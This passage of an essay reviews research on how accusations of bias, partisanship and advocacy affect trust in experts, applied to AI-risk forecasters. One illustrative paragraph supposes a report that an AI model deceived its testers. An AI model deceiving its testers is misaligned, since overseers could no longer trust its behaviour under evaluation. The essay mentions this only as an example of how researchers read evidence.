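|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower | about the same | 26% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower | about the same | 16% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower | 18% lower | 3% higher |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower | 60% lower | 12% lower |

People's willingness to read an article by the scientist followed a similar pattern. When Alabrese and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 new respondents, credibility fell in much the same way. The neutral scientist appears to have scored about 7.2 out of 10, which would put the strong Democrat at about 6.4 and the strong Republican at about 4.4.

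Part of the strong Republican's loss may come from what that particular tweet claimed, because each political position had only one biography and one tweet. The evidence is stronger that more extreme scientists lost more credibility, mostly among people on the other side. Scientists whose discipline matched the tweet's topic did no better than the rest.

In a smaller test, 135 journalists, most of them liberal, rated a scientist who was a strong Republican 33 per cent less credible than a neutral one. They rated a strong Democrat 5 per cent less credible, a difference that could have been due to chance. Journalists decide which experts to quote, so an expert who loses credibility with them may never reach an audience that would have been more sympathetic.

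Scientists overestimate how much trust they lose by posting about politics on social media. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 researchers from around the world how much people trusted scientists who do not post about politics, and asked them to guess the figure for those who do. The researchers predicted an average loss of 30 per cent, but the measured loss was 16.6 per cent. Most thought it acceptable to express political opinions on topics within their expertise but not on others. The experiment provides no evidence that the public makes this distinction.

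### Whether policy advocacy and partisan display differ

The experiments suggest that the public tolerates a scientist who recommends a policy more readily than one who shows party allegiance. Wilson did not measurably lose credibility by calling for limits on coal plants, nor did the Dutch professor by telling people what to do with their gardens. The partisan scientists lost credibility even when their views were moderate.

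But no single experiment has had the same scientist recommend a policy to one group and show a party allegiance to another. The studies took place in different countries, up to a decade apart, and measured credibility in different ways. Their subjects ranged from garden tiles to American party politics. The tweets used by Alabrese and colleagues also dealt with political issues, so the profiles combined allegiance with opinions about policy. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to how divisive the subjects were as to the kind of statement.

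Alabrese and colleagues came closest to separating these influences in another task about a fictional economist. In one version he posted about economic theory, and in another about new research showing that certain policies harm migrants' health, a finding that suits the left. Two more versions kept the migration research and added either "advocate for equality" or "proud patriot" to his biography.

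On the research alone, Democrats found him 8.6 per cent more credible than the economist who discussed theory, and Republicans found him 12 per cent less credible. The label "advocate for equality" raised his credibility by a further 1.7 per cent among Democrats and lowered it by another 5 per cent among Republicans. The label "proud patriot" raised it by 5 per cent among Republicans and lowered it by 8.6 per cent among Democrats, cancelling what he had gained with them from the research. Apart from that drop among Democrats, the labels changed his credibility less than the research did.

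The economist had only reported a result in his own field and recommended nothing, yet people still took the result as a sign of which side he was on. The nuclear power post may have worked similarly, since its policy recommendation put Wilson on an unexpected side. If so, whether a scientist advocates matters less than whether the audience takes the statement as support for its opponents. A call to test AI models before release might then do no harm to a researcher's credibility while few people connect it with a party, but damage that credibility once more people do, even if the researcher's message stays the same.

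Experts who report their estimates and leave policy to others, as they are often advised to do, will still not look neutral to people who regard the estimate itself as partisan. Staying quiet about policy may help with everyone else, but the experiments do not show by how much.

### What researchers have measured on AI

Direct evidence on AI is scarce. The small experiment in Field's survey gave AI experts different texts about technological risk, but it varied the message, not the motives of the person delivering it. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, varied the source in a larger experiment. Zhang recruited 635 Chinese adults in April 2026 and showed each of them, for 40 seconds, a mock post about an AI risk on the Chinese social network Weibo. The post came from an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or influencers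 who comment on science. The risk was either visible or invisible, making 12 combinations with about 53 people in each.

Zhang measured how credible people found the post and how much they feared AI, as well as their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it. She published the raw data in June 2026 with a description of the design but no findings. The comparison between AI companies and scientists should be especially useful. People should find a company's warning about its own technology at least as credible as a scientist's if they treat it as reluctant testimony, and less credible if they treat it as marketing. The experiment will not show what an accusation does, because no post questioned anybody's motives. Its results also may not apply outside China, where readers may trust companies and the government differently.

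Until there are better studies, predicting how accusations affect opinion about AI risk means extrapolating from medicine and climate change. One weakness of this extrapolation is that Barnes and colleagues chose claims on which nobody had a firm opinion, and people with no opinion are easy to persuade. Many people already have views on AI, and they may accept an accusation against an expert they disagree with while dismissing the same accusation against one they like.

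The direction of the interest was also obvious in the medical example, since a consultant for a foot powder company has a reason to praise the powder. It is much less obvious whether an AI company gains from warnings about AI, and the public hears confident claims both ways. People who cannot tell which way a motive pushes may ignore it, or may distrust the company whatever it says. The experiments on conflicts of interest do not show which reaction to expect, because they only used interests with a clear direction.

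In these experiments, the accused scientist offered no defence, and nobody accused his accuser. In the AI debate, people on each side accuse those on the other, often within a day. The accusations might cancel out, leaving people to judge the arguments, or they might lower trust in everyone. The finding that a second reason for distrust adds little does not help to predict which will happen, because it concerns two charges against one person.

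Accusations of bias could have more effect in the AI debate than in the climate debate, because experts do not agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Van Antwerpen and colleagues put the agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming at about 97 per cent, so a listener who discounts one advocate can easily find other scientists, with different employers and politics, who agree on the basic facts. A listener who discounts an AI forecaster's estimate may have nothing comparable to put in its place.

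The policies also differ, and nobody knows whether the public would see a call for a pause in AI development as more like limits on coal plants or nuclear power. The answer could change quickly, since the experiments on advocacy measured reactions to a single text, while people hear from prominent AI researchers repeatedly over months or years.

Finally, none of the experiments asked how probable people thought a harm was, so they don't directly test whether accusations change beliefs about risk. They recorded opinions of a scientist, or agreement with a claim on a short scale. The last of the three experiments with newspaper articles shows that trust in a person can fall while belief in the disputed claim does not change. A more direct test would give everyone the same estimate from the same researcher, say a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2050. Some people would also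 learn who funds her, some that she campaigns for a pause, and some that she supports a political party. A second version would use a researcher who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. Asking participants for their own probability before and after would show whether an accusation changes how dangerous they think AI is or only what they think of the researcher.

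## Motivated reasoning, and why each side finds bias in the other

People who accuse an expert of advocacy bias often accept that the expert is sincere. They allege motivated reasoning, which could make a campaigner overestimate the risk from AI or an engineer underestimate it. It could also lead either to see bias in a colleague who simply reached a different conclusion.

### How a wish becomes a belief

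Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They accept the conclusion only if they succeed, so they cannot believe whatever they like.

People who want to reach a particular conclusion begin by searching their memory for support. Students who want to believe that they will do well at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and think up reasons why their personality suits academic work. They do not realise that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have argued the opposite if they had wanted to believe it. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers.

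People also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. In an experiment that Kunda ran with B. R. Sherman, participants read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version caffeine sped up the disease's progress, and in the other it slowed it. Heavy caffeine users found the study less persuasive when caffeine was harmful, and light users when it was helpful. Both groups also listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. They still recognised which parts of the method were strong, but rated them lower than other participants did.

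Taber and Lodge found in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) that knowledgeable people with strong opinions spent longer on political arguments they disagreed with. These participants used most of the extra time to find fault with the arguments, although they had been told to set their feelings aside.

Suppose two AI researchers read a report that a model deceived its testers. The first hopes AI is safe and asks whether the testers' instructions pushed the model into it. The second has warned of deception for years and accepts the report. When another report finds that models obey orders to shut down, only the second researcher asks about the instructions. Each question is reasonable, so neither researcher notices a double standard. An observer could detect it only by comparing how each researcher treated both reports.

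Kunda stresses that evidence limits what people can persuade themselves to believe. She cites an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which participants read two studies of whether capital punishment deters crime, one that agreed with their opinion and one that did not. They criticised the methods of the unwelcome study more. But when they had read only one study and had not yet been shown any criticisms of it, everyone moved towards its conclusion. People's wishes should therefore influence their beliefs most where the evidence is easy to dispute, as it is on the chance of human extinction from AI.

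Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. In studies Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew about this requirement before they saw the information. An expert who has already formed an estimate may therefore gain little from learning that she will have to defend it. Wanting to be accurate also made some participants give more weight to irrelevant details.

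### Who counts as an expert

Motives may also affect whom people regard as an authority. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) examined why the public disagrees about facts on which most scientists agree. They asked Americans whether they would tell a friend that a book's author seemed to be an expert. The author always had a doctorate from one major university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, but his position on a disputed risk, such as climate change, varied.

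In a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people were more likely to call a scientist an expert when his position matched the one common among people who shared their cultural values. Kahan and colleagues call the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit one's values "cultural cognition". It could explain how groups with opposite views can all claim to follow the experts, since each group counts different people as experts. A reader who dislikes Geoffrey Hinton's warnings can say that he no longer works at a leading lab, and one who dislikes Yann LeCun's reassurance can say that he has a company to run. Both statements are true, but each reader can avoid applying the same standard to the expert they prefer.

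The theory also seemed to imply that telling people about a scientific consensus would drive opposed groups further apart, because each group would dismiss unwelcome news. Experiments on climate change have mostly not shown this. People can apparently resist an individual expert and still respond to learning that nearly all experts agree. Neither side in the debate over AI risk can cite such a consensus.

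### Whether clever people are more biased

An experiment by Kahan and colleagues suggested that skill with numbers makes the problem worse. They gave Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 of the 298 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. The cream seems to do harm, since 75 per cent of users improved compared with 84 per cent of the others, but many people conclude from the largest number, 223, that it works.

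People who were good with numbers did better on this version. Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. In that group, the more numerate participants disagreed along political lines more than the less numerate ones did. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, working through the figures when the obvious answer is unwelcome and stopping when it is welcome. They called this motivated numeracy.

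In 2023, however, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported that they had tested this idea on a large representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. A critic therefore has little basis for claiming that technical ability makes forecasters better at fooling themselves, whether they fear AI or dismiss the danger. Expertise does not seem to protect people from bias either. Kahan notes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion.

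### The same pattern without a motive

A more basic objection to experiments of this kind is that people who want different conclusions usually also start with different beliefs. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), Druckman and McGrath argue that this difference can produce the same results even if everybody wants only the truth. A person with good reason to think a claim false also has reason to doubt a source that asserts it.

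Suppose an expert is reliable with probability 0.5. If reliable, he reports the truth. Otherwise, he says "high risk" half the time regardless of the evidence. If the risk is high, he says so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. If it is low, he says "high risk" with probability 0.25. His warning is three times as probable if the risk is high, so it triples every reader's odds that the risk is high.

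The warning makes both readers more worried by tripling their odds. A reader who starts at 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) moves to 92 per cent (12 to 1), and one who starts at 5 per cent (1 to 19) moves to 14 per cent (3 to 19).

After the warning, the worried reader trusts the expert more and the sceptical reader trusts the expert less. The worried reader expected a warning with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.65. The probability that the risk was high and a reliable expert reported it was 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.65 gives a 62 per cent chance that the expert is reliable, up from 50. For the sceptical reader, the same calculation gives 0.025/0.275, or 9 per cent. She thinks high risk is improbable, so a warning is much more likely to have come from an expert whose warnings don't depend on the risk.

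Now suppose both readers hear a second expert, whom they initially consider as reliable as the first, say "low risk". The two statements cancel out, and both readers return to their original beliefs about the risk, but their opinions of the experts remain changed.

| | Reader who starts at 80% | Reader who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in high risk after the warning | 92% | 14% |
| Trust in the warning expert | 62% | 9% |
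| Belief in high risk after hearing both experts | 80% | 5% |
| Trust in the warning expert after hearing both | 53% | 3% |
| Trust in the reassuring expert after hearing both | 13% | 63% |

Neither reader has a financial interest, a cause or a preferred answer, yet each ends up trusting one expert and dismissing the other. An observer who saw only their opinions of the experts could easily accuse both of motivated reasoning.

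The loss of trust can then divide the readers on other subjects, even ones on which they began in agreement. Suppose both start at 50 per cent on whether a new safety test works, and then both hear the experts disagree about it. If an expert who is reliable on the first question is also reliable on this one, the worried reader moves to 70 per cent confidence in the warning expert's answer, while the sceptic moves to 20 per cent.

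This calculation does not justify either reader's starting point. If the sceptic had no good grounds for her 5 per cent, she has none for distrusting the warning expert. The calculation also does not reproduce Lord, Ross and Lepper's finding that participants' views on capital punishment became more extreme after they read both studies. In the example, neither reader's view on the main question changes overall. But the same mixed evidence would move their views further apart if they had trusted different experts from the start.

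Little (2025), in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, proves more generally that when researchers do not measure what people believed beforehand, they can explain any apparent effect of motive equally well by assuming different starting beliefs. Someone who accuses a forecaster of wishful thinking usually has the same problem, since few forecasters have published what they believed before they joined a lab or a campaign.

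### Experiments that change the wish

To separate motive from belief, researchers need people who believe the same things but want different answers. Kunda concedes that most of the studies she reviewed did not do this, though the few that tried got similar results. In one of them, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, caffeine use made no difference. Men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, but the article did not threaten them. The effect among women also disappeared when the article described the danger as minor.

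Other researchers have given participants a reason to want a particular answer. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people fail this puzzle because they look only for cards that fit the rule. When the rule implied that participants might die early, or that an unflattering stereotype about them was true, about half chose the cards that could disprove it, compared with about 15 per cent of other participants. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) told people that their personality matched a randomly chosen country, such as France, and put them on its "team". Even this trivial loyalty slightly affected their judgements. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured both what people believed and what they wanted to be true, and found that each separately affected how they rated a study's methods.

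*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises four political experiments with 8,558 participants in total. In one from 2014, people read about an American energy law and which party supported it. Some first learned that they would have to explain why they belonged to their party, and they followed the party more closely than a control group did. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, and their opinions were no different from the control group's. Reminding people of their party allegiance therefore strengthened partisan reasoning, at least on an energy law, although people may do some of it without a reminder.

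Pate and colleagues tested whether language models show the same effects. The models mostly did not, so asking chatbots to answer as members of the public would is a poor substitute for asking people.

Together, these experiments give good evidence that wishes affect reasoning, but much less reason to think that wishes explain most disagreements, because the effects are often small and many older results have another explanation. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists three questions about the theory that are still open.

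### How far small biases could move an AI risk estimate

Motives can easily influence estimates of AI risk. Kahneman and Klein (2009), who began with opposed views on expert intuition, agreed that it is trustworthy only where events follow stable patterns and experts get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players work under these conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not, and people who estimate the chance of human extinction get no feedback at all.

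Small biases can compound across the many judgements a forecaster makes. Suppose the correct estimate is 10 per cent, and a forecaster who wants a high answer inflates the odds by a fifth at each of four steps: choosing what to read, assessing it, remembering it and deciding which experts to believe. The odds roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and the estimate becomes 19 per cent. A forecaster with an equal bias in the other direction would arrive at 5 per cent. Each would have reached their estimate sincerely and without making an obvious mistake.

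The figure of a fifth is an assumption, and a forecaster's biases may not all push the same way. Even so, biases of this size cannot easily explain the full range of expert opinion. The odds at 50 per cent are about 1,000 times the odds at 0.1 per cent. Two forecasters with the same evidence would have to be biased by a fifth in opposite directions at about 19 steps to end up that far apart. Some estimates may contain much larger biases, but the most extreme disagreements probably also involve different assumptions about how AI will develop.

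The way a forecaster sets out the problem also affects the estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He got about 5 per cent, which he later raised to 10. Nate Soares argued in the same year that several things must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent.

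Suppose each list has six steps and a forecaster gives every step a 60 per cent chance. The list of steps to catastrophe then implies about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while the list of steps to survival implies about 95 per cent, because survival itself gets only 5 per cent. A forecaster who habitually gives middling answers could therefore reach either extreme, depending on which list they started with.

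A researcher's wishes could influence which list they choose, but so could their training or the first paper they happened to read. Without knowing which it was, readers can check whether Carlsmith missed a route to catastrophe and whether humanity needs everything on Soares's list. They can also check that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, because multiplying unconditional probabilities gives too low a result when the steps tend to happen together.

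### Why opponents look biased

Lee Ross and other psychologists use the term "naive realism" for people's tendency to feel that they see the world as it is. People therefore expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them, and they conclude that anyone who disagrees is uninformed, unable to reason properly or biased. If the opponent is obviously well informed and clever, bias is the only explanation left. This may be why accusations of bias are so common among AI researchers, who can seldom dismiss each other as ignorant or stupid.

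People rarely apply the same suspicion to themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described several common biases to participants, who said they were less prone to them than other people. In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves above average on various personal qualities read that most people overrate themselves this way. Most still said their own ratings had been accurate or even too modest.

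Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, but look for it in others by examining behaviour and interests. Motivated reasoning happens without their noticing, so they find no sign of it in their own thoughts. A safety researcher and her critic each remember weighing the evidence carefully, but he sees her grant and she sees his shares in an AI company. This also helps explain Scott Alexander's complaint that accusations of bias have "nowhere to go".

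Learning about bias does not adequately correct it. Kahan remarks that the research on motivated reasoning should be humbling, unless people's own motivated reasoning leads them to see it only in those who disagree. Someone who has read about the caffeine experiments has a new, scientific-sounding way to dismiss an opponent. Accusations of bias can also come from motivated reasoning, because a person who wants to reject an estimate can find a respectable reason in the forecaster's salary, friends or past statements.

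None of this shows that an accused expert is unbiased. People with the blind spot may underestimate their own bias rather than overestimate other people's, so an accuser who has it may still be right about the opponent.

### From disagreement to conflict

Accusations of bias also change how people in a dispute treat each other. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin found that participants saw people who disagreed with them as biased, and the more biased they thought an opponent was, the more they preferred confrontation to cooperation. Because hostile people might simply be quicker to see bias, Kennedy and Pronin also led some participants to believe that an opponent was biased, and these participants chose more confrontational responses. They also found that people who respond this way appear more biased to others, who then become less willing to cooperate with them.

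These results describe a spiral in which an accusation provokes hostility, and the hostility seems to confirm the accusation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a critic says her donors pay her to frighten people. She stops answering his technical objections and posts a list of his investments. He takes this as proof that she cares more about her cause than about the truth. But an unbiased forecaster might be just as angry at a false accusation. If so, her anger has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and neither the critic nor onlookers can infer from it whether she was biased before the accusation.

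*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of almost 3,000 people, who were American Democrats and Republicans, Israelis, or Palestinians. Participants tended to attribute their own side's part in the conflict to love of its own group, and the other side's part to hatred of its opponents. Israelis who showed this pattern more strongly were also less willing to compromise and less hopeful that the conflict could end. The asymmetry shrank when the researchers paid Americans for accurate answers about the other party.

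People argue about AI in similar terms. Those who warn of its risks say they want to protect humanity and their opponents want money or power, while those who favour fast development say they want to cure diseases and their opponents want control. But rival AI researchers are not at war, and many have worked together for years. Jacob Coxon, for instance, vouched for the sincerity of the colleagues whose work he had just condemned. The pattern may therefore be weaker among researchers than among strangers who follow the dispute on X. Neither Kennedy and Pronin nor Waytz and colleagues studied professional forecasters.

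### How experts explain their own disputes

In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues compared how experts and outsiders explain scientific disputes. In 2017 they surveyed 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts and 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, a subject that involves little money or politics. They also surveyed 697 students in Dublin and 1,914 graduates of the University at Buffalo. The experts answered questions about their own field, while the students and graduates answered questions about climate science.

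Participants rated possible causes of disagreement from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). On average, graduates rated political ideology 3.3 and financial incentives 3.2. Climate scientists rated the same causes 2.5 and 2.1, while astrophysicists rated them 0.9 and 1.2 for their own field. Astrophysicists rated the difficulty of getting the right data 3.0, compared with climate scientists' 2.1.

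Climate scientists may see less influence from money and ideology because they know their colleagues, or because of the bias blind spot. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The astrophysicists did acknowledge at least one personal motive, though. They rated scientists' reluctance to give up theories that represent their life's work at 2.3, slightly above the climate scientists' rating of 1.9.

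The fields also differed in how they regarded dissent. On a seven-point scale, astrophysicists tended to agree that an equally well-informed colleague's disagreement sometimes made them less confident (4.5), while climate scientists tended to disagree (3.6). Climate scientists were more likely to doubt that an expert who rejected the dominant view was well informed (5.0, compared with 4.1). Beebe and colleagues find this unsurprising because many people who pose as climate experts in the media are not experts. Climate science also has much more settled evidence on its central questions than cosmic ray physics does.

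Like the debate over climate change, the debate over AI risk involves money and politics, but evidence on its central question is even harder to obtain than data on cosmic rays. If AI researchers dismissed dissenters the way climate scientists do, they would lack the body of evidence that can justify it.

Political pressure may also discourage experts from admitting uncertainty. American climate experts reported less disagreement in their field than climate experts from other countries, averaging 1.0 versus 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 3. Beebe and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that Americans may play down disagreement because they know that opponents of climate policy could exploit it. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that a question about disagreement makes Americans think of the basic fact of warming and others think of finer points. If the first explanation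 is right, fear of hostile accusations can distort what experts report. A safety researcher could similarly hesitate to lower her estimate in public because critics would call it a confession.

### Whether AI risk has become a party question

Polarisation can mean that groups move towards opposed views, or that views on an issue line up with political identity. The second meaning matters here because people are likely to find an expert less credible if they think the expert is on the other political side. In early 2025, Americans distrusted AI scientists more than other scientists, but political identity explained little of this distrust.

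Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked representative samples of American adults to rate scientists on 13 items, two of which concerned bias. Each item was scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. They asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. The last row of the table gives the difference between liberals' and conservatives' average scores across all 13 items.

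| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Able to overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Liberal–conservative difference | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans scored AI scientists below the midpoint of 3 on both points about bias, and scored other scientists above it. Someone who accuses an AI expert of bias is therefore telling many people something they already suspect. Americans did consider AI scientists fairly competent. AI scientists' lowest score was for unintended consequences.

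Ideology accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in opinions about AI scientists in 2025, down from 7 per cent a year earlier. The figure for climate scientists was 31 per cent. Liberals had a better opinion of all three groups, but the difference for AI scientists was small and had shrunk. Walter and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet become politicised in the United States.

The researchers also tested which opinions were associated with support for federal research funding. People who thought AI research beneficial and AI scientists credible were more likely to support it. After accounting for these and other opinions, the researchers detected no link between seeing scientists as unbiased and supporting funding, whether for AI, climate science or science in general. Perceived bias could still affect support indirectly by making scientists seem less credible. Respondents rated "AI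 scientists" as one group and may have pictured an engineer who builds chatbots, a professor who warns about them or both, so the scores don't show which side of the risk debate people consider more biased.

Political views also made little difference in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in every country, and US support was among the highest. Participants also chose between pairs of imaginary policies, and were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

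People's position on the left or right did not predict their support for regulation or the kind of policy they preferred, but their view of the danger did. Those who thought AI was risky supported regulation more and had a stronger preference for safety. However, Lundgren and Tallberg combined the seven countries when they analyzed ideology, so the average could hide a division between American parties. Left-right position is also not the same as party affiliation.

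Both surveys took place before the resignations and accusations of autumn 2026, so they cannot show whether that dispute divided the parties. Nor can the poll that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, because a majority that large can exist even when the parties are far apart. If one party made up 45 per cent of the public and contained everybody who did not favour a slowdown, about half its members would still favour one, compared with everyone in the other party. To detect a change, pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after September 2026 and compared the answers by party.

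Low polarisation in 2025 may not last. Pate and colleagues summarise a 2013 experiment on oil drilling and a bill to help young immigrants. Participants who read that the parties were far apart on an issue moved towards their own party's position and rated the arguments for it as stronger, while those who read that the parties were not polarised did not. Some may have reasonably taken a party's stance as information about a policy they knew little about, but that would produce the same division. The users of X who say that AI safety groups serve left-wing aims are telling people that the issue is partisan. If enough people came to believe this, views on AI risk could begin to follow party lines without any new evidence about AI.

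## How an accused expert can answer

Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 at 20 per cent, and a critic points out that a campaign group pays her salary. Experts in this position often call the accusation a fallacy or accuse the critic of similar bias. Neither reply helps listeners judge how far to rely on the 20 per cent estimate.

### Why the two usual replies fail

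A researcher accused of bias can fairly answer "That's an ad hominem" when the accusation is used against an argument she has published. But listeners mostly have to take her word for her 20 per cent risk estimate, so they have good reason to ask who pays her, and calling the question a fallacy doesn't answer it.

She could instead point out that the critic owns shares in an AI company, but listeners who believe both accusations then have reason to discount both people. His shares also don't weaken his accusation, because anyone can confirm that a campaign group pays her. They would matter more if the accusation depended on his word, for instance if he claimed that she had privately admitted to exaggerating.

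Accusing the accuser of bias may not gain an expert much trust. In one experiment by van Antwerpen and colleagues, readers trusted a scientist only slightly more when the person disputing her findings had a vested interest (6.32 out of 10, compared with 6.05). None of the critics in the experiment alleged bias, so readers may respond differently to an accuser. A counter-accusation also risks the escalation that Kennedy and Pronin described.

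### A reply in six steps

A more useful reply gives listeners the information they need to decide how far to trust the expert:

1. State the interest fully.
2. Admit what it could have distorted.
3. Say which parts of the claim other people can check and which rest on the expert's word.
4. Point to people without the interest, including some who disagree.
5. Name evidence that would change the estimate.
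6. Remove the interest where possible.

The expert states the interest first because listeners need to know about it to judge everything else. Removing the interest comes last because it usually takes time, although an expert who expects an accusation would do better to start with it. Psychologists have tested several of these steps separately, but none of the experiments below tested the whole reply or used an estimate of AI risk.

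### How disclosure can backfire

In a full disclosure, the expert states who pays them, how much, and what would make the payment rise or stop. An expert who says "I own shares worth about $2 million, which would lose value if the government halted training" lets listeners see how large the interest is and which policies it might lead the expert to oppose, while "I have ties to industry" gives them almost no information.

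But disclosure can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment that Cain published with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Others examined the jars closely and sent the estimators written advice.

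Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, but others earned more when the estimators guessed too high. In one version, a note in large, bold type told estimators about this conflict of interest, and in another they learned nothing about it. The table gives averages in dollars, and the jars actually held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
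|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated their private estimates by about $3, and those with a disclosed conflict by about $7. Estimators who knew about the conflict seemed to discount the advice more, though this difference could have been due to chance. They did not discount it enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their individual guesses were further from the truth than those of estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, although their average of $18.14 was almost exactly right because high and low guesses cancelled out.

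Most students undervalued the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the right answer. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 if they kept it hidden and $255,000 if they disclosed it. This time estimators significantly discounted advice that came with a disclosure, but disclosure again made the advice more biased.

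Cain's two explanations are that advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say and exaggerate to make up for it, or that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin-jar task and suggest that competition for clients may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. AI experts care about their reputations too, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way they can check an estimate of the coins in a jar.

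Listeners are also bad at correcting for a bias they know about. Cain and Moore gave 112 students general knowledge questions, each with a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others from someone who wanted them to answer too low. Others read that it was random, or that its author "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference.

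Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Few people in the AI debate are obviously lying, so the less encouraging results are probably the better guide.

An expert should still disclose an interest. Experiments by Barnes and colleagues suggest that if a critic reveals it first, she may lose as much credibility as she would from a real flaw in her work. But she should keep her estimate the same when she discloses. If she published 20 per cent before disclosing her funding, anyone can see whether she has since raised it to 30. She also shouldn't expect listeners to work out how much to correct for her interest, and the later steps of the reply give them more information to judge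 by.

### Declaring a cause

Some experts are committed to a cause rather than having a financial interest. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how people react when a scientist admits to such a commitment. They showed 494 American adults the last slide of a talk by a fictional Dr Riley Spence on BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Spence concluded in some versions that BPA harms people and in others that it does not. In some versions he also said that he valued economic growth or public health.

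On a seven-point scale, people trusted Spence 0.89 points less when he declared economic values than when he declared none, and 0.46 points less when he declared health values. In a second experiment, with 482 people, Spence recommended stricter or looser regulation. Trust was 1.05 points lower when he declared economic values and 0.27 points lower when he declared health values, though the 0.27-point drop could be due to chance. No group of readers, including those who shared his values, trusted him significantly more for declaring them.

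Openness about a personal connection to the research topic had more mixed effects in *When research is me-search*. People who liked veganism trusted a researcher on the subject more if it affected the researcher personally, while people who disliked veganism trusted the researcher less. A safety researcher who says she campaigns for a pause may similarly please people who want one and put off people who don't.

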